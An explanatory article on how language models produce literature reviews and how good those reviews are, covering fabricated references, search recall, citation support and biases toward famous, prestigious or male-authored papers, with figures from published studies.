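# The quality of AI-generated literature reviews

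## What a literature review has to do, and how a language model writes one

A literature review describes what is known about a question. Its author selects earlier work, summarizes and evaluates it, and explains how the findings relate to each other. Most research papers contain a short review near the start. Longer reviews are separate articles, which computer scientists usually call surveys. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write reviews on request, with section headings and a long list of references.

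*Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026), which compares six versions of one review on food systems, distinguishes two purposes of a literature review. The review gives readers the background they need to understand new research, and writing it helps the researcher master the field, because it requires reading. A model can serve the first purpose, at least in appearance. It can hardly serve the second, since a researcher who has not read the papers still does not know them after the model has written the review. Lahlou and colleagues also describe a "catch 22", in which judging whether a paper is good requires knowledge of the field that the review was supposed to supply. Human authors get out of it slowly, by reading, searching again with better terms and reading more.

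Methodologists divide a literature review into six steps: formulating the problem, searching the literature, screening the results, assessing their quality, extracting the data, and analysing and synthesising them. The first five are information retrieval, and most people would think of only the last as writing a review. In practice the steps overlap, and scientists seldom read every candidate paper in full.

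How much of this the author must write down depends on the type of review. The author of a systematic review decides in advance which databases and keywords to use and which studies qualify, and publishes those rules. According to *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025), researchers introduced this form to keep personal bias out and to let others reproduce the result. A narrative review leaves search and selection to the author's judgement. This difference affects how easily readers can check a model's work. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system that follows PRISMA, the standard reporting guideline for systematic reviews, researchers set the eligibility criteria, and the software then searches, screens, fetches full texts and extracts data. Anyone can check its output against those criteria. A narrative review has no such written criteria, so nothing in it shows that something was left out. The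 main subject here is the narrative review.

### From memory alone

The simplest way to get a review from a language model is to give it a question and no documents. The model then writes both the text and the references from patterns it learned in training, without searching for papers, reading them or taking notes.

Tang, Duan and Cai (2025), in *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, had five 2024 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, write literature reviews on 1,105 topics. Each topic came from a review published in 2023 by Annual Reviews, a nonprofit publisher of reviews by invited experts. The models received the human review's title, keywords and abstract and had to write about 1,000 words with ten references. That input is rather generous, because an abstract already shows how the human author divided the subject.

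A model in this position can easily fabricate a reference by citing a work that does not exist. Such references do reach print, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) documents. *ResearchPilot* (2026) objects that a single prompt tends to blur retrieval and reasoning, and that the user cannot easily inspect where a claim came from. These problems would remain even if the model had a perfect memory. Tang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most researchers still used models this way.

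### With retrieval

Retrieval means looking up documents in a database or on the web and giving them to the model before it writes. OpenScholar, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, is a good example. It uses 45 million open-access papers, split into 234 million passages of up to 250 words (Asai, He et al., 2024). Each question then goes through five stages.

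1. **Search.** The system fetches the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question. It also turns the question into keywords, takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and adds ten results from a web search. These make up the candidate pool, all the papers under consideration before any selection. If a paper from the web search is open access, its full text goes in; otherwise only the abstract does.
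2. **Screening.** A smaller model scores every passage against the question. The system keeps the best, with at most three passages from any one paper, and mixes citation counts into the score.
3. **Draft.** The language model writes an answer with citation markers that point to particular passages.
4. **Feedback.** The model writes up to three comments on its own draft (that it leaves out results of some kind, for example), searches again if a comment calls for it, and revises.
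5. **Citation check.** The model goes through the statements that need a source and, where one has none, inserts a citation from the passages it holds.

The citations in the resulting answer lead to real papers, but the model has worked from perhaps 750 words of each. The system has also used citation counts twice, which favors papers that are already well known. The last stage adds sources to sentences already written, the reverse of how a careful author works. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, similarly criticize most earlier survey-writing systems for relying on abstracts alone and attaching citations afterwards.

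Earlier systems, such as AutoSurvey from 2024, added an outline to the procedure. They retrieved papers, drew up headings, and wrote each section from the papers retrieved for it. Each stage ran once, so a mistake in the search or the outline carried through to the finished text, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SurveyWeave*.

Retrieval has not eliminated bad citations everywhere. When *Nature* accepted the OpenScholar paper, Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) described general-purpose AI systems as still prone to citing irrelevant work or inventing sources. Ai2 has its own system to promote, and the announcement gives no new measurements.

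### As a deep research agent

A deep research agent is a language model that searches, reads and takes notes over many steps, then writes a report with citations. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into planning queries, acquiring information, managing a memory of intermediate findings and generating the answer. The agent repeats this process, so what it reads in one round can change what it looks for in the next.

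According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome they need and can pick websites or upload files. ChatGPT proposes a research plan, which the user can edit, and the user can interrupt the search while it runs. ChatGPT then produces a structured report with citations, a list of sources and a history of the research. In Anthropic's version, a lead agent plans the work, sends out one or two worker agents for a factual lookup and ten or more for a many-sided question, and merges their findings. Each worker agent logs where its evidence came from. The design also includes a separate citation agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

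*Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) instructs its agent to write an "evidence card" for each valuable finding immediately and to record gaps and contradictions as it searches. The agent may stop when it has completed its plan, when it has used up its rounds, or when further searching would add very little. To apply the last condition, the agent has to estimate what unseen papers would add, using only the papers it has already found.

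This design is harder to apply to surveys. Zhang and colleagues note that an ordinary deep research report draws on dozens of web pages, while a survey needs hundreds or thousands of papers and must exclude neighbouring topics that share its vocabulary. Their system, SurveyWeave, dates from November 2026 and uses a rule to decide when to stop screening papers. A language model first labels about 500 candidates as relevant or not. The system then fits a simple statistical model to these labels, which takes little enough computation to rank the thousands or tens of thousands of candidates that a search returns. The language model judges the ranked papers in batches of 100 and stops after two consecutive batches with fewer than 4% relevant papers, so a search can end while three papers in every hundred are still relevant. For background, SurveyWeave adds works that its core papers cite, up to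 16√*n* works for *n* core papers, or 320 for a core of 400.

Outlining, assigning papers to sections and writing come next. Other recent systems take the same route but differ in how much they read.

- **LiRA**, which Go and colleagues ran on GPT-4o mini, builds its outline from the abstracts or full texts of up to 50 papers. It writes subsections of about 1,000 words in parallel, and it cites papers by full title, which helps to hold the model to the references it received.
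- **DeepSurvey**, which Yang and colleagues ran on MiMo-V2.5, reads full texts. It writes a note on each paper's methods, assumptions and limitations, compares papers in clusters, and assigns them to subsections before any drafting. A citation check follows every paragraph.

SurveyWeave goes furthest in correcting itself, because it can reopen the search and the outline when a gap appears during writing. However, its checks start from the papers it has already collected. One agent verifies that the text covers the main approaches in those papers, so this check would not catch an approach that the search missed altogether.

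### Six faults, in order of depth

Each of these steps can go wrong, and some of the resulting faults take much more knowledge to notice than others. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether later school start times raise teenagers' grades. The papers in this example are fictitious.

| Fault | In the example | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The reference does not exist | The review cites Harmon's *Sleep and the School Bell*, which nobody wrote | A search for the title |
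| Its details are wrong | Okoro's paper is real, but the year and the journal are not the right ones | The catalogue record |
| It is off the topic | Petrov studied night-shift nurses | The abstract |
| It does not support the sentence | The review credits Dahl with showing that grades rose; Dahl measured only sleep | The paper itself |
| It is cited but not used | Imre ran the largest trial and found no change in grades; the review lists Imre among "studies of start times" and moves on | The paper, and some idea of its weight |
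| The set of sources misrepresents the field | Every study comes from wealthy American suburbs; a dozen from elsewhere, most of which found no gain, are missing | Knowledge of papers that are not on the page |

The top two rows are easy to confuse. Tang and colleagues count a reference as real if its title matches a known paper's by at least 80% and one other detail agrees, or if the title doesn't match but three of the six other details do. A reference can therefore count as real and still have the wrong year and page numbers. The depth of an error also doesn't always match the harm it does. A wrong page number is a nuisance. Everything the review says about Imre is true, but it doesn't report the trial's finding, which might have changed the answer. The review lacks engagement there, meaning whatever it does with a source beyond naming it: reporting the finding, judging its strength, and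 relating it to other work.

### Recall, precision and citation support

Studies of these faults rely on two ratios, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the relevant papers that a search found, and precision is the share of the found papers that are relevant. If 40 papers are relevant to school start times, and a search returns 50 papers of which 30 are relevant, recall is 30/40, or 75%, and precision is 30/50, or 60%. Precision is easier to establish because researchers can inspect the papers found. Calculating recall requires the total number of relevant papers, which nobody knows for an open field. Researchers often use the reference list of a human-written review instead, as Tang and colleagues do for what they call the overlap rate, although that list is itself one author's selection.

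Recall and precision have a different meaning when applied to citation support, which is whether the cited work says what the citing sentence attributes to it. Asai and colleagues define citation recall as the share of statements needing a source that are supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement and whose removal would weaken that support. If a review has 20 statements that need a source and 16 are properly supported, its citation recall is 80%. If it has 25 citations and 15 meet both conditions for precision, its citation precision is 60%.

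Tang and colleagues use "precision" to mean only the share of references that exist. A published precision of 90% may therefore mean that 90% of the references are real, are relevant, or support the sentences that cite them. Even a perfect score on both citation measures would not rule out the fault in the table's last row. The review of school start times could quote all its suburban studies correctly and still mislead readers.

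If a review passes the first tests but fails the later ones, a specialist has a chance of noticing, because they know the literature well enough to see what is missing or misread. A non-specialist, however well educated, lacks that knowledge. Lahlou and colleagues describe a "bias of ignorance", in which a paper is left out because it never entered the pool, not because it was weighed and rejected, and nothing in the review shows that it is missing. They knew their subject, but the AI-written review still "seemed competent" to them until they examined it closely. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025) recommends the tool to people who want to get "oriented in an unfamiliar space", which describes non-specialists fairly exactly.

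## Searching for papers: what never enters the pool

A review can cite only papers that its author or software has found. Nobody considers the papers that the search misses, and nothing in the review shows that they are missing, as with the studies of school start times.

### References from memory

The pool is smallest when a model can draw only on its training. In one task, Tang and colleagues gave five models the title and keywords of a published review and asked for the ten most relevant studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) did best: 52% of its references existed and 24% appeared in the human review. The figures were 22% and 19% for GPT-4o, and 3% and 8% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

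Llama's result can't be literally correct, because any work on a published reference list exists. The matching rule probably caused the error. Under this rule, a reference with the wrong title still counts as a match if three other details agree. Journal, year and volume tend to agree together, so an invented article in the right volume of *Science* can match a real one. The overlap figures are therefore likely to be too high, especially for weak models. They are also percentages of the model's ten references, not of the human list. A review in this series often cites more than a hundred works, so even ten matching references would leave out most of them.

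Tang and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5 (August 2025), write short reviews without a search tool, on the topics of 651 reviews published in 2025. Only 26% of its references existed, compared with 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 2023 reviews. Yet GPT-5's text covered 81% of the human reviews' key points, while Claude's covered 62%. The two sets of reviews differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of the models, but it shows that a model can cover most of the key points on a topic even when most of its references don't exist.

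### References that do not exist

Many of the other references are fabricated. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli et al., 2024) gave three chatbots the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews on shoulder injuries. It counted a reference as fabricated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that measure, the models, all now long obsolete, fabricated 29% (GPT-4), 40% (GPT-3.5) and 91% (Google's Bard) of their references.

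Fewer fabrications reach print, because authors, editors and referees can catch them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked up each title in the academic indexes Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then tried Google Scholar for those they couldn't match. Some real references fail such a check because of garbled formatting or an obscure source. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess, rather than labelling individual references as fabricated.

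By August 2025 this excess was 1.91% of references on SSRN (an archive for social science and law), 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on the biology archive bioRxiv. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Most affected papers have only a few, scattered among real ones. Peer review seldom removes them. Zhao and colleagues traced fabricated references from bioRxiv preprints to the journal versions and found that 85% remained.

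*Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, reports far lower numbers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers published since January 2023. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, each fitted to the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the study.

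At the end of 2025, the letter's rate was about one fabricated reference in 7,700. The excess Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central a few months earlier was one in 370, roughly twenty times as high. Much of the gap probably exists because Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out 23%, as HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports. A work that does not exist has no identifier, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's number. Practical Neurology points out that the team also did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. The larger figure may be too high, because any other rise in hard-to-match references since 2022 would count as fabrication.

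Review articles had a higher rate of fabricated references than other papers in the *Lancet* audit (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000 papers). In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz said that reviews have longer reference lists and that researchers use AI most often to summarize large literatures. If a review cites twice as many works as an ordinary paper, each of its references is less likely to be fabricated, even though the rate per paper is 57% higher. A chatbot that Topaz used to polish a commentary inserted an invented reference, which he missed when he checked the citations but a journal editor caught.

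Counts like these are easy to get wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of 50 survey papers about language models, first reported that 17% of references were fabricated. The corrected version, which takes the references from the papers' source files, puts the figure at about 0.14%.

Retrieval removes the main cause of invented references, because a system can copy references from database records instead of generating them. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that fabrications were still increasing when their data ended, well after chatbots had gained web search. Perhaps many authors still use models without web search, or the models write references without looking them up. Invented works have also begun to appear in Google Scholar because published papers cite them, and later searches can return them as if they were real. Software can check whether a cited title exists,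 but it has no title to check when a review omits a paper, and retrieval can supply only the papers that the search reaches.

### How a search loses papers

Most of the relevant papers that a search misses are lost because of the query. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share researchers' taste in ideas, compares two ways of collecting papers on code generation. Filtering by that keyword found only a small fraction of the works that authoritative surveys cite. Following citations from paper to paper found many more, because much of the work a field builds on does not use the field's name. For example, a study of teenagers' body clocks may be decisive for a review of school start times without ever using the phrase "school start times".

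Language models write search queries of very uneven quality. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a model wrote search strategies for 81 systematic reviews. Average recall was 62%, but 35 of the searches found every target study and 18 found none. In an improved run, 62 searches found every target study and three still found none. A user who sees only the results cannot tell whether the search found all the relevant studies or missed them.

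Details unrelated to the subject also affect how many relevant papers a chatbot finds. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, asked three chatbots the same medical questions and changed only the opening sentence. The chatbots found 43% of the relevant studies on average when the user claimed to be a researcher who synthesizes evidence, and 36% when the user claimed to be a patient.

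A paper may also be missing from the index, though this is the smaller problem for journal articles and preprints. Zhao and colleagues could match 95% of their references by title in two free indexes. Very recent preprints can be missing because nothing cites them yet and no one has filed them under a subject. Many books and older texts have a catalogue entry but no abstract, so a search that compares meanings can use little more than the title.

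Paywalls usually hide a paper's text but leave its abstract visible, so the paper can enter the pool only through its abstract. Suppose a study of teenage car crashes reports in one table that grades rose after a school changed its start time. If the abstract mentions only crashes, a search for grades will miss the study, even though the full text would show that it belongs in the review. Liu and colleagues reported that 56% of the studies the chatbots found were open access, against 45% of those they missed, but this difference was not statistically significant.

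Finally, every list of results has a cut-off. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) tried to recover the references of 250 computer science papers from June 2025. Plain keyword search never found more than about 15% of these references, however long the list of results. Their own system also followed the references of the papers it found, and its recall passed 80%, but only in lists of 10,000 papers. With their best ranking method, based on the 2025 model Qwen3, recall varied with the cut-off as follows.

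| Results kept | Share of the cited papers among them | Share of results that the paper cites |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% | 1.9% |

A model that reads only the first 100 results therefore misses more than three quarters of the cited papers, although the search found most of the missed papers and ranked them lower. Sahu and colleagues also gave their system the full text of the finished paper, which offers far more to search with than the question someone has when starting a review.

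### Search agents against published reviews

Three recent tests compare what AI systems find with what human authors cited. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used 63 computer science papers that appeared on arXiv between April and June 2025. Each system received a paper's abstract and had to write the paper's related-work section, a short literature review. The benchmark measures reference coverage, the share of important references in the human version that the system also cites. A model classified a reference as important if the author could not have left it out or replaced it with another.

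*TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven deep research agents on how many of the papers cited in expert surveys they could find, and later repeated the test with three newer agents. Liu and colleagues used 20 reviews published in the summer of 2026 by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They asked each question in July 2026, using ordinary chat with web search rather than deep research mode.

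| Test | System | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues: important references in related-work sections | OpenAI Deep Research (2025) | 18.7% |
| | Search agent with o3 (April 2025) | 16.5% |
| | Search agent with Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 13.1% |
| *TaxoBench*: papers cited in expert surveys | Deep research agent with o3 | 20.9% |
| | Best of three newer agents | 25.1% |
| Liu and colleagues: studies included in Cochrane reviews | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 63.1% |
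| | Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | 37.0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 17.3% |

The medical test has the highest figure but is also the easiest. The Cochrane reviews each cover one narrow question and include 22 studies on average, whereas a survey covers a whole field. The chatbots could also have found the Cochrane review itself on the web, although their instructions were to exclude reviews. The table therefore can't show how much search improved between 2025 and 2026. None of the tests includes the strongest models of December 2026.

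Patel and colleagues let their systems search only arXiv, which holds about 63% of the works that the human authors cited. This restriction explains part of the low coverage, but not most of it. When one system used a general web search service instead, its coverage rose only from 15% to 16%, and with another service it fell to 7%. The missing papers also affected the content of the reviews. Giving that system the important references directly raised the share of essential facts in its reviews from 31% to 53%.

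Checking the papers that the systems do cite would not reveal any of this. OpenAI Deep Research chose sources that scored slightly higher for relevance (0.63) than those the human authors chose (0.59). In the medical test, Gemini named only about four studies per answer. Cochrane had included 69% of them, the best rate of the three chatbots, but Gemini's recall was the worst. In *TaxoBench*, by contrast, the newer agents improved their recall mainly by listing more papers, and their precision fell.

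The studies missed in the medical test were also not a random sample. Of the 442 studies in the Cochrane reviews, 114 did not appear in any of the 720 answers. These were older than the others (the median year was 2009, against 2014), less often cited, and smaller (a median of 97 participants, against 195). Once Liu and colleagues accounted for all these factors together, only size still mattered, and a study with twice as many participants had 50% higher odds of being found by a chatbot. If small trials of a treatment tend to give different results, a review that misses them will get the overall picture wrong, although favoring large trials is a reasonable rule for a reader in a hurry.

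The same search may not give the same result twice. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Leon and Kudelka, 2026) compared four widely available AI tools with a librarian's search of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, using sixteen runs and keeping at most 20 records from each. Requests in ordinary language often returned too few records, many with faulty details, and the results overlapped little with the librarian's. The tools did better when they first turned the request into a Boolean query, which combines keywords with AND and OR, but repeated runs still produced different sets. The final set contained 37 eligible studies, so a single run limited to 20 records could have found at most 54% of them.

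### Human reference lists as a standard

All these figures are measured against the papers that people cited, but people miss papers too, and they cite some for reasons other than relevance. To check the human lists, Sahu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B (2025) rate the relevance of more than 9,000 references from their 250 papers. It judged only 51% of the human authors' references at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of those that the best ranking methods chose. The human authors were also about 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or one of their co-authors.

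This is weaker evidence against human authors than it looks. The model compared each paper with the title and abstract of the cited work, and the ranking methods had a large advantage because they had used the same information to choose papers. An author may rightly cite a statistical method or a piece of software whose abstract has nothing to do with the topic. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not check the model's ratings against human ones. Their finding about collaborators is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on those ratings, although it concerns only about one reference in twenty.

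How much weight a list deserves depends on how its author made it. Patel and colleagues call the human list one reasonable set among several. Even their narrower list of important references is uncertain, since doctoral students agreed with the model on only 66% of the labels. Some of the other sources a system finds may serve just as well, so a score of 19% on this test doesn't necessarily mean that it missed 81% of what it needed. Cochrane's lists are a firmer standard, because a trial that meets a systematic review's published criteria belongs in the review no matter who searches for it. When GPT-5.5 misses 37% of such trials, the gap is much harder to explain as a difference in taste. Cochrane's authors can still overlook a study, and they may have overlooked some of the studies that only the chatbots cited. It would help to know how a second expert would score on the same lists.

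### Estimating what was missed

Someone writing the first review of a question has no earlier list to compare with, but they can search twice to estimate how many papers they missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose that one search finds 40 relevant papers and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second search has found 12 of the first one's 40 papers, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all the other relevant papers, then its own 30 papers are 30% of the total, and the total is about 100:

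40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the searches have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different papers, so about 42 are still missing.

The estimate is valid only if the second search is no more likely to find papers that the first one found than papers it missed. Two searches with the same bias break this condition. For example, 50 of the 100 papers might be well known and 50 obscure. The first search finds 36 well-known papers and 4 obscure ones, and the second finds 27 and 3. Both draw mainly on the same 50 papers, so they will have about 20 in common instead of 12. The formula then gives 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The searches have found 50 different papers between them, so only 10 seem to be missing, when 50 are. The estimate also leaves out papers that neither search can reach, such as books absent from both indexes.

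We can test this on real data from Liu and colleagues. Across all their answers, Claude found 236 of the Cochrane studies and ChatGPT found 303, with 212 in common. The formula gives a total of 337, which suggests that the two chatbots together missed about ten studies, but they actually missed 115. Both tended to find the large trials and overlook the small ones, so their results overlapped enough to make each search seem nearly complete.

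The estimate will instead be too high if the searches cover different parts of a field, such as medical journals and education journals, because they will share few papers. A narrative reviewer who wants a cautious estimate should pair searches that work differently but could each reach the whole field, such as a keyword search and a specialist's list of papers.

Testing a search on papers the author already knows is less reliable if those papers helped shape the search. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that its main search found 145 of 146 eligible studies already known. It warns that this result is not an independent measure of recall, because the researchers had developed the search terms using studies they knew they had missed.

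## Choosing among the papers found

Source-selection bias is a consistent tendency to cite some kinds of papers over others for reasons other than their relevance to the question. Suppose a search on school start times returns 60 relevant studies, and the review has room for 20. If the author picks the 20 best-known studies, or the 20 that found higher grades, the reference list will be correct, but the conclusion may be wrong. Readers can detect this bias, like a gap in the search, only by comparing the chosen papers with the ones left out.

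### How people choose

Researchers favored highly cited papers long before language models existed. A paper with many citations is easier to find and safer to cite, so it tends to gain more citations. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price described this process mathematically in 1976, and sociologists call it the Matthew effect, after a Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. The bias does limited harm as long as the famous papers are also good.

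Choosing papers by their results is worse. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) mapped the citations among 242 papers that discussed one medical claim, that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease damages the muscles of patients with a rare muscle disease. The papers favored studies that supported the claim over those that weakened it, and many that repeated the claim had no data about it. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx et al., 2017) combined the evidence from many fields. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as articles without them, and articles that reported confirming their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many as those that did not. If half the studies of a question confirm a hypothesis, the second ratio gives them about 73% of the citations.

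People also increasingly neglect old work. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) found that the average cited work is about 15 years old in history and nine in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. In that field, citations to work more than ten years old have fallen by 12.8% from their peak in 2015. Comparing a model's references with human reference lists can therefore show whether the model is more or less biased than people, but not whether it is unbiased.

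### Famous papers

The models' bias toward popular papers is larger. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from the introductions of 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 (2023) to supply them from memory. The real works it suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, behaved similarly.

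In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4o on 10,000 papers from across the sciences and humanities. About 90% of the real works it suggested were among the most-cited 10% of their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the human rate.

GPT-4o may suggest highly cited papers only because it remembers their titles better. A model can reproduce a title correctly only if the title appeared often enough in its training data, and famous titles appear most often. When it tries to cite an obscure paper, it is more likely to fabricate the reference, and fabricated references are excluded from the count. The second study tested this explanation by comparing the model's real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of the human author's most-cited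 references. The model's suggestions still had more citations, so GPT-4o was adding more famous works as well as recalling the best-known ones on the human list.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten newer but mostly small models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, again without search. The median real reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in the four fields studied has 50 to 100. Between 77% and 92% of the real references were open access, compared with 50–55% of the literature as a whole.

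These contrasts are weaker evidence than they seem. Naser's prompts asked for the "most important and influential" papers or the "most significant recent advances", and a person would also answer these with famous papers. The models' choices should therefore be compared with the works that people cite, as in the two earlier studies, rather than with the average paper. The models also fabricated least in language technology, a field that publishes nearly everything openly, and this raises the open-access share of the real references.

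Naser recommends keeping only references that several models name independently. Of the works named by at least three models, 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of those named by only one. This filter would remove most fabricated references, but probably most little-known papers too.

One study seems to contradict this. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 papers in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on a list of important papers. However, the researchers had chosen the papers on that list partly by citation count, so almost any other selection would have averaged fewer citations.

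### Gender, country and prestige

All of these models worked from memory. A model with retrieval chooses from the papers its search returns, and researchers can test directly what affects that choice by changing only one detail of a paper.

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested whether the gender of authors' names affects which papers a model picks. Models from around 2024 received the abstract of a real article and 20 to 48 of its references, and had to pick the ten most relevant. Each reference appeared sometimes with male names and sometimes with female ones. GPT-4o favored male names whether men were the majority or the minority in the pool. In the comparison with the largest overall gap, a male name raised a paper's chance of selection by about 9%. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku favored whichever gender was more common in the pool, by about 3 to 6%. In pools with equal numbers of men and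 women, no model showed a significant difference. Telling the models to treat all authors neutrally helped only a little, but a developer can solve the problem by hiding the names from the model.

Tian and colleagues also asked their three models to name important scholars, and found no significant difference in gender, race or country between those scholars and the ones on an expert list. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a list of 50 people is too short to reveal small differences, and a model that matches a mostly male list preserves the existing imbalance.

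Models are less biased by personal ties than people, who tend to cite themselves and their co-authors, as noted above. In the larger study by Algaba and colleagues, GPT-4o suggested fewer works by a paper's own authors than the paper had cited. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) likewise found that models have a weaker preference than people for socially close authors, and that models' preference for popular papers varies with the purpose of the citation.

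Prestige has a larger effect, although the best-known figure exaggerates it. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a question and ten computer science papers, and asked for the best one. The models saw each paper's title and abstract, along with details of its status: its authors, their institutions and citation records, the journal or conference, and the paper's citation count. When the researchers swapped the status details between well-known and little-known papers, the models changed their pick in 39.2% of cases. GPT-5.4 (2026) changed its pick least often, in 22.4% of cases, and the small Llama 3.1 8B (2024) most often, in 63.2%.

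The models ran on default settings, under which the same prompt can give different answers, so some picks would have changed even without the swap. Only 40.9% of the changed picks went to a paper with higher status. The drop in picks for well-known papers is better evidence that status mattered. These papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the picks with their own details, but only 32.5% after the swap. Random variation would not produce a drop of about 20 points in one group, so much of these papers' lead must have come from their status.

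By contrast, when Jinadu and colleagues gave middling papers inflated details, the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked them slightly less often than chance would predict.

Telling the models to ignore prestige changed their explanations more than their picks. With the strictest instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the share of changed picks fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. Some of the remaining changes are due to chance, so the true gap between explanations and picks may be smaller. Still, a user who read only the explanations would underestimate how much prestige continued to affect the picks.

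The name of the journal or conference seems to matter most. In a pilot with three small models, Jinadu and colleagues found that it had the strongest influence and that the authors' institution had almost none. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the journal's prestige had 5.7 times the effect of the institution's when models rated papers.

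### An experiment without status signals

To test whether status was the only cause of the bias, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues removed every sign of status and left the model only the text to judge (*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, August 2026).

1. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a method of training a small model to imitate a large one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure papers and classics.
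2. They kept the titles and abstracts, invented the authors' surnames, reassigned the years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts.
3. For each of 120 prompts, they drew a panel of 30 papers at random. The model had to write a short review or a position piece that cited at most ten of them.
4. As a baseline, a program picked the same number of papers from the same panel at random. It repeated this 150 times for every prompt.

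The random panels replace a search, so no paper has an advantage from being easier to find. Each paper appeared about 30 times. A model that cites ten papers per prompt makes 1,200 citations in total, or ten per paper if it spreads them evenly.

Alemohammad and colleagues used two measures of concentration. One is the top-decile share, the share of all citations that go to the most-cited tenth of the papers, here 12 of the 120. An even spread would give 10%, and random choice gives 15.6% because some papers are chosen more often by chance. The practical maximum is about 30%, because a model can cite a paper only when the panel includes it. Twelve papers cited at every opportunity would collect about 360 of the 1,200 citations.

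The second measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. Here it is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of the citations. If four papers have ten citations each, every share is 0.25 and the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one paper has 25 citations and the other three have five each, the index is 0.625² + 3 × 0.125² = 0.44. Unlike the top-decile share, the index uses every paper's share. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of papers that would produce the same value if they shared the citations equally.

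| Model | Top-decile share | Concentration index | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 0.0146 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 0.0157 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 0.0157 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 0.0156 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 0.0154 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 0.0141 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 0.0143 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 0.0124 | 3 |
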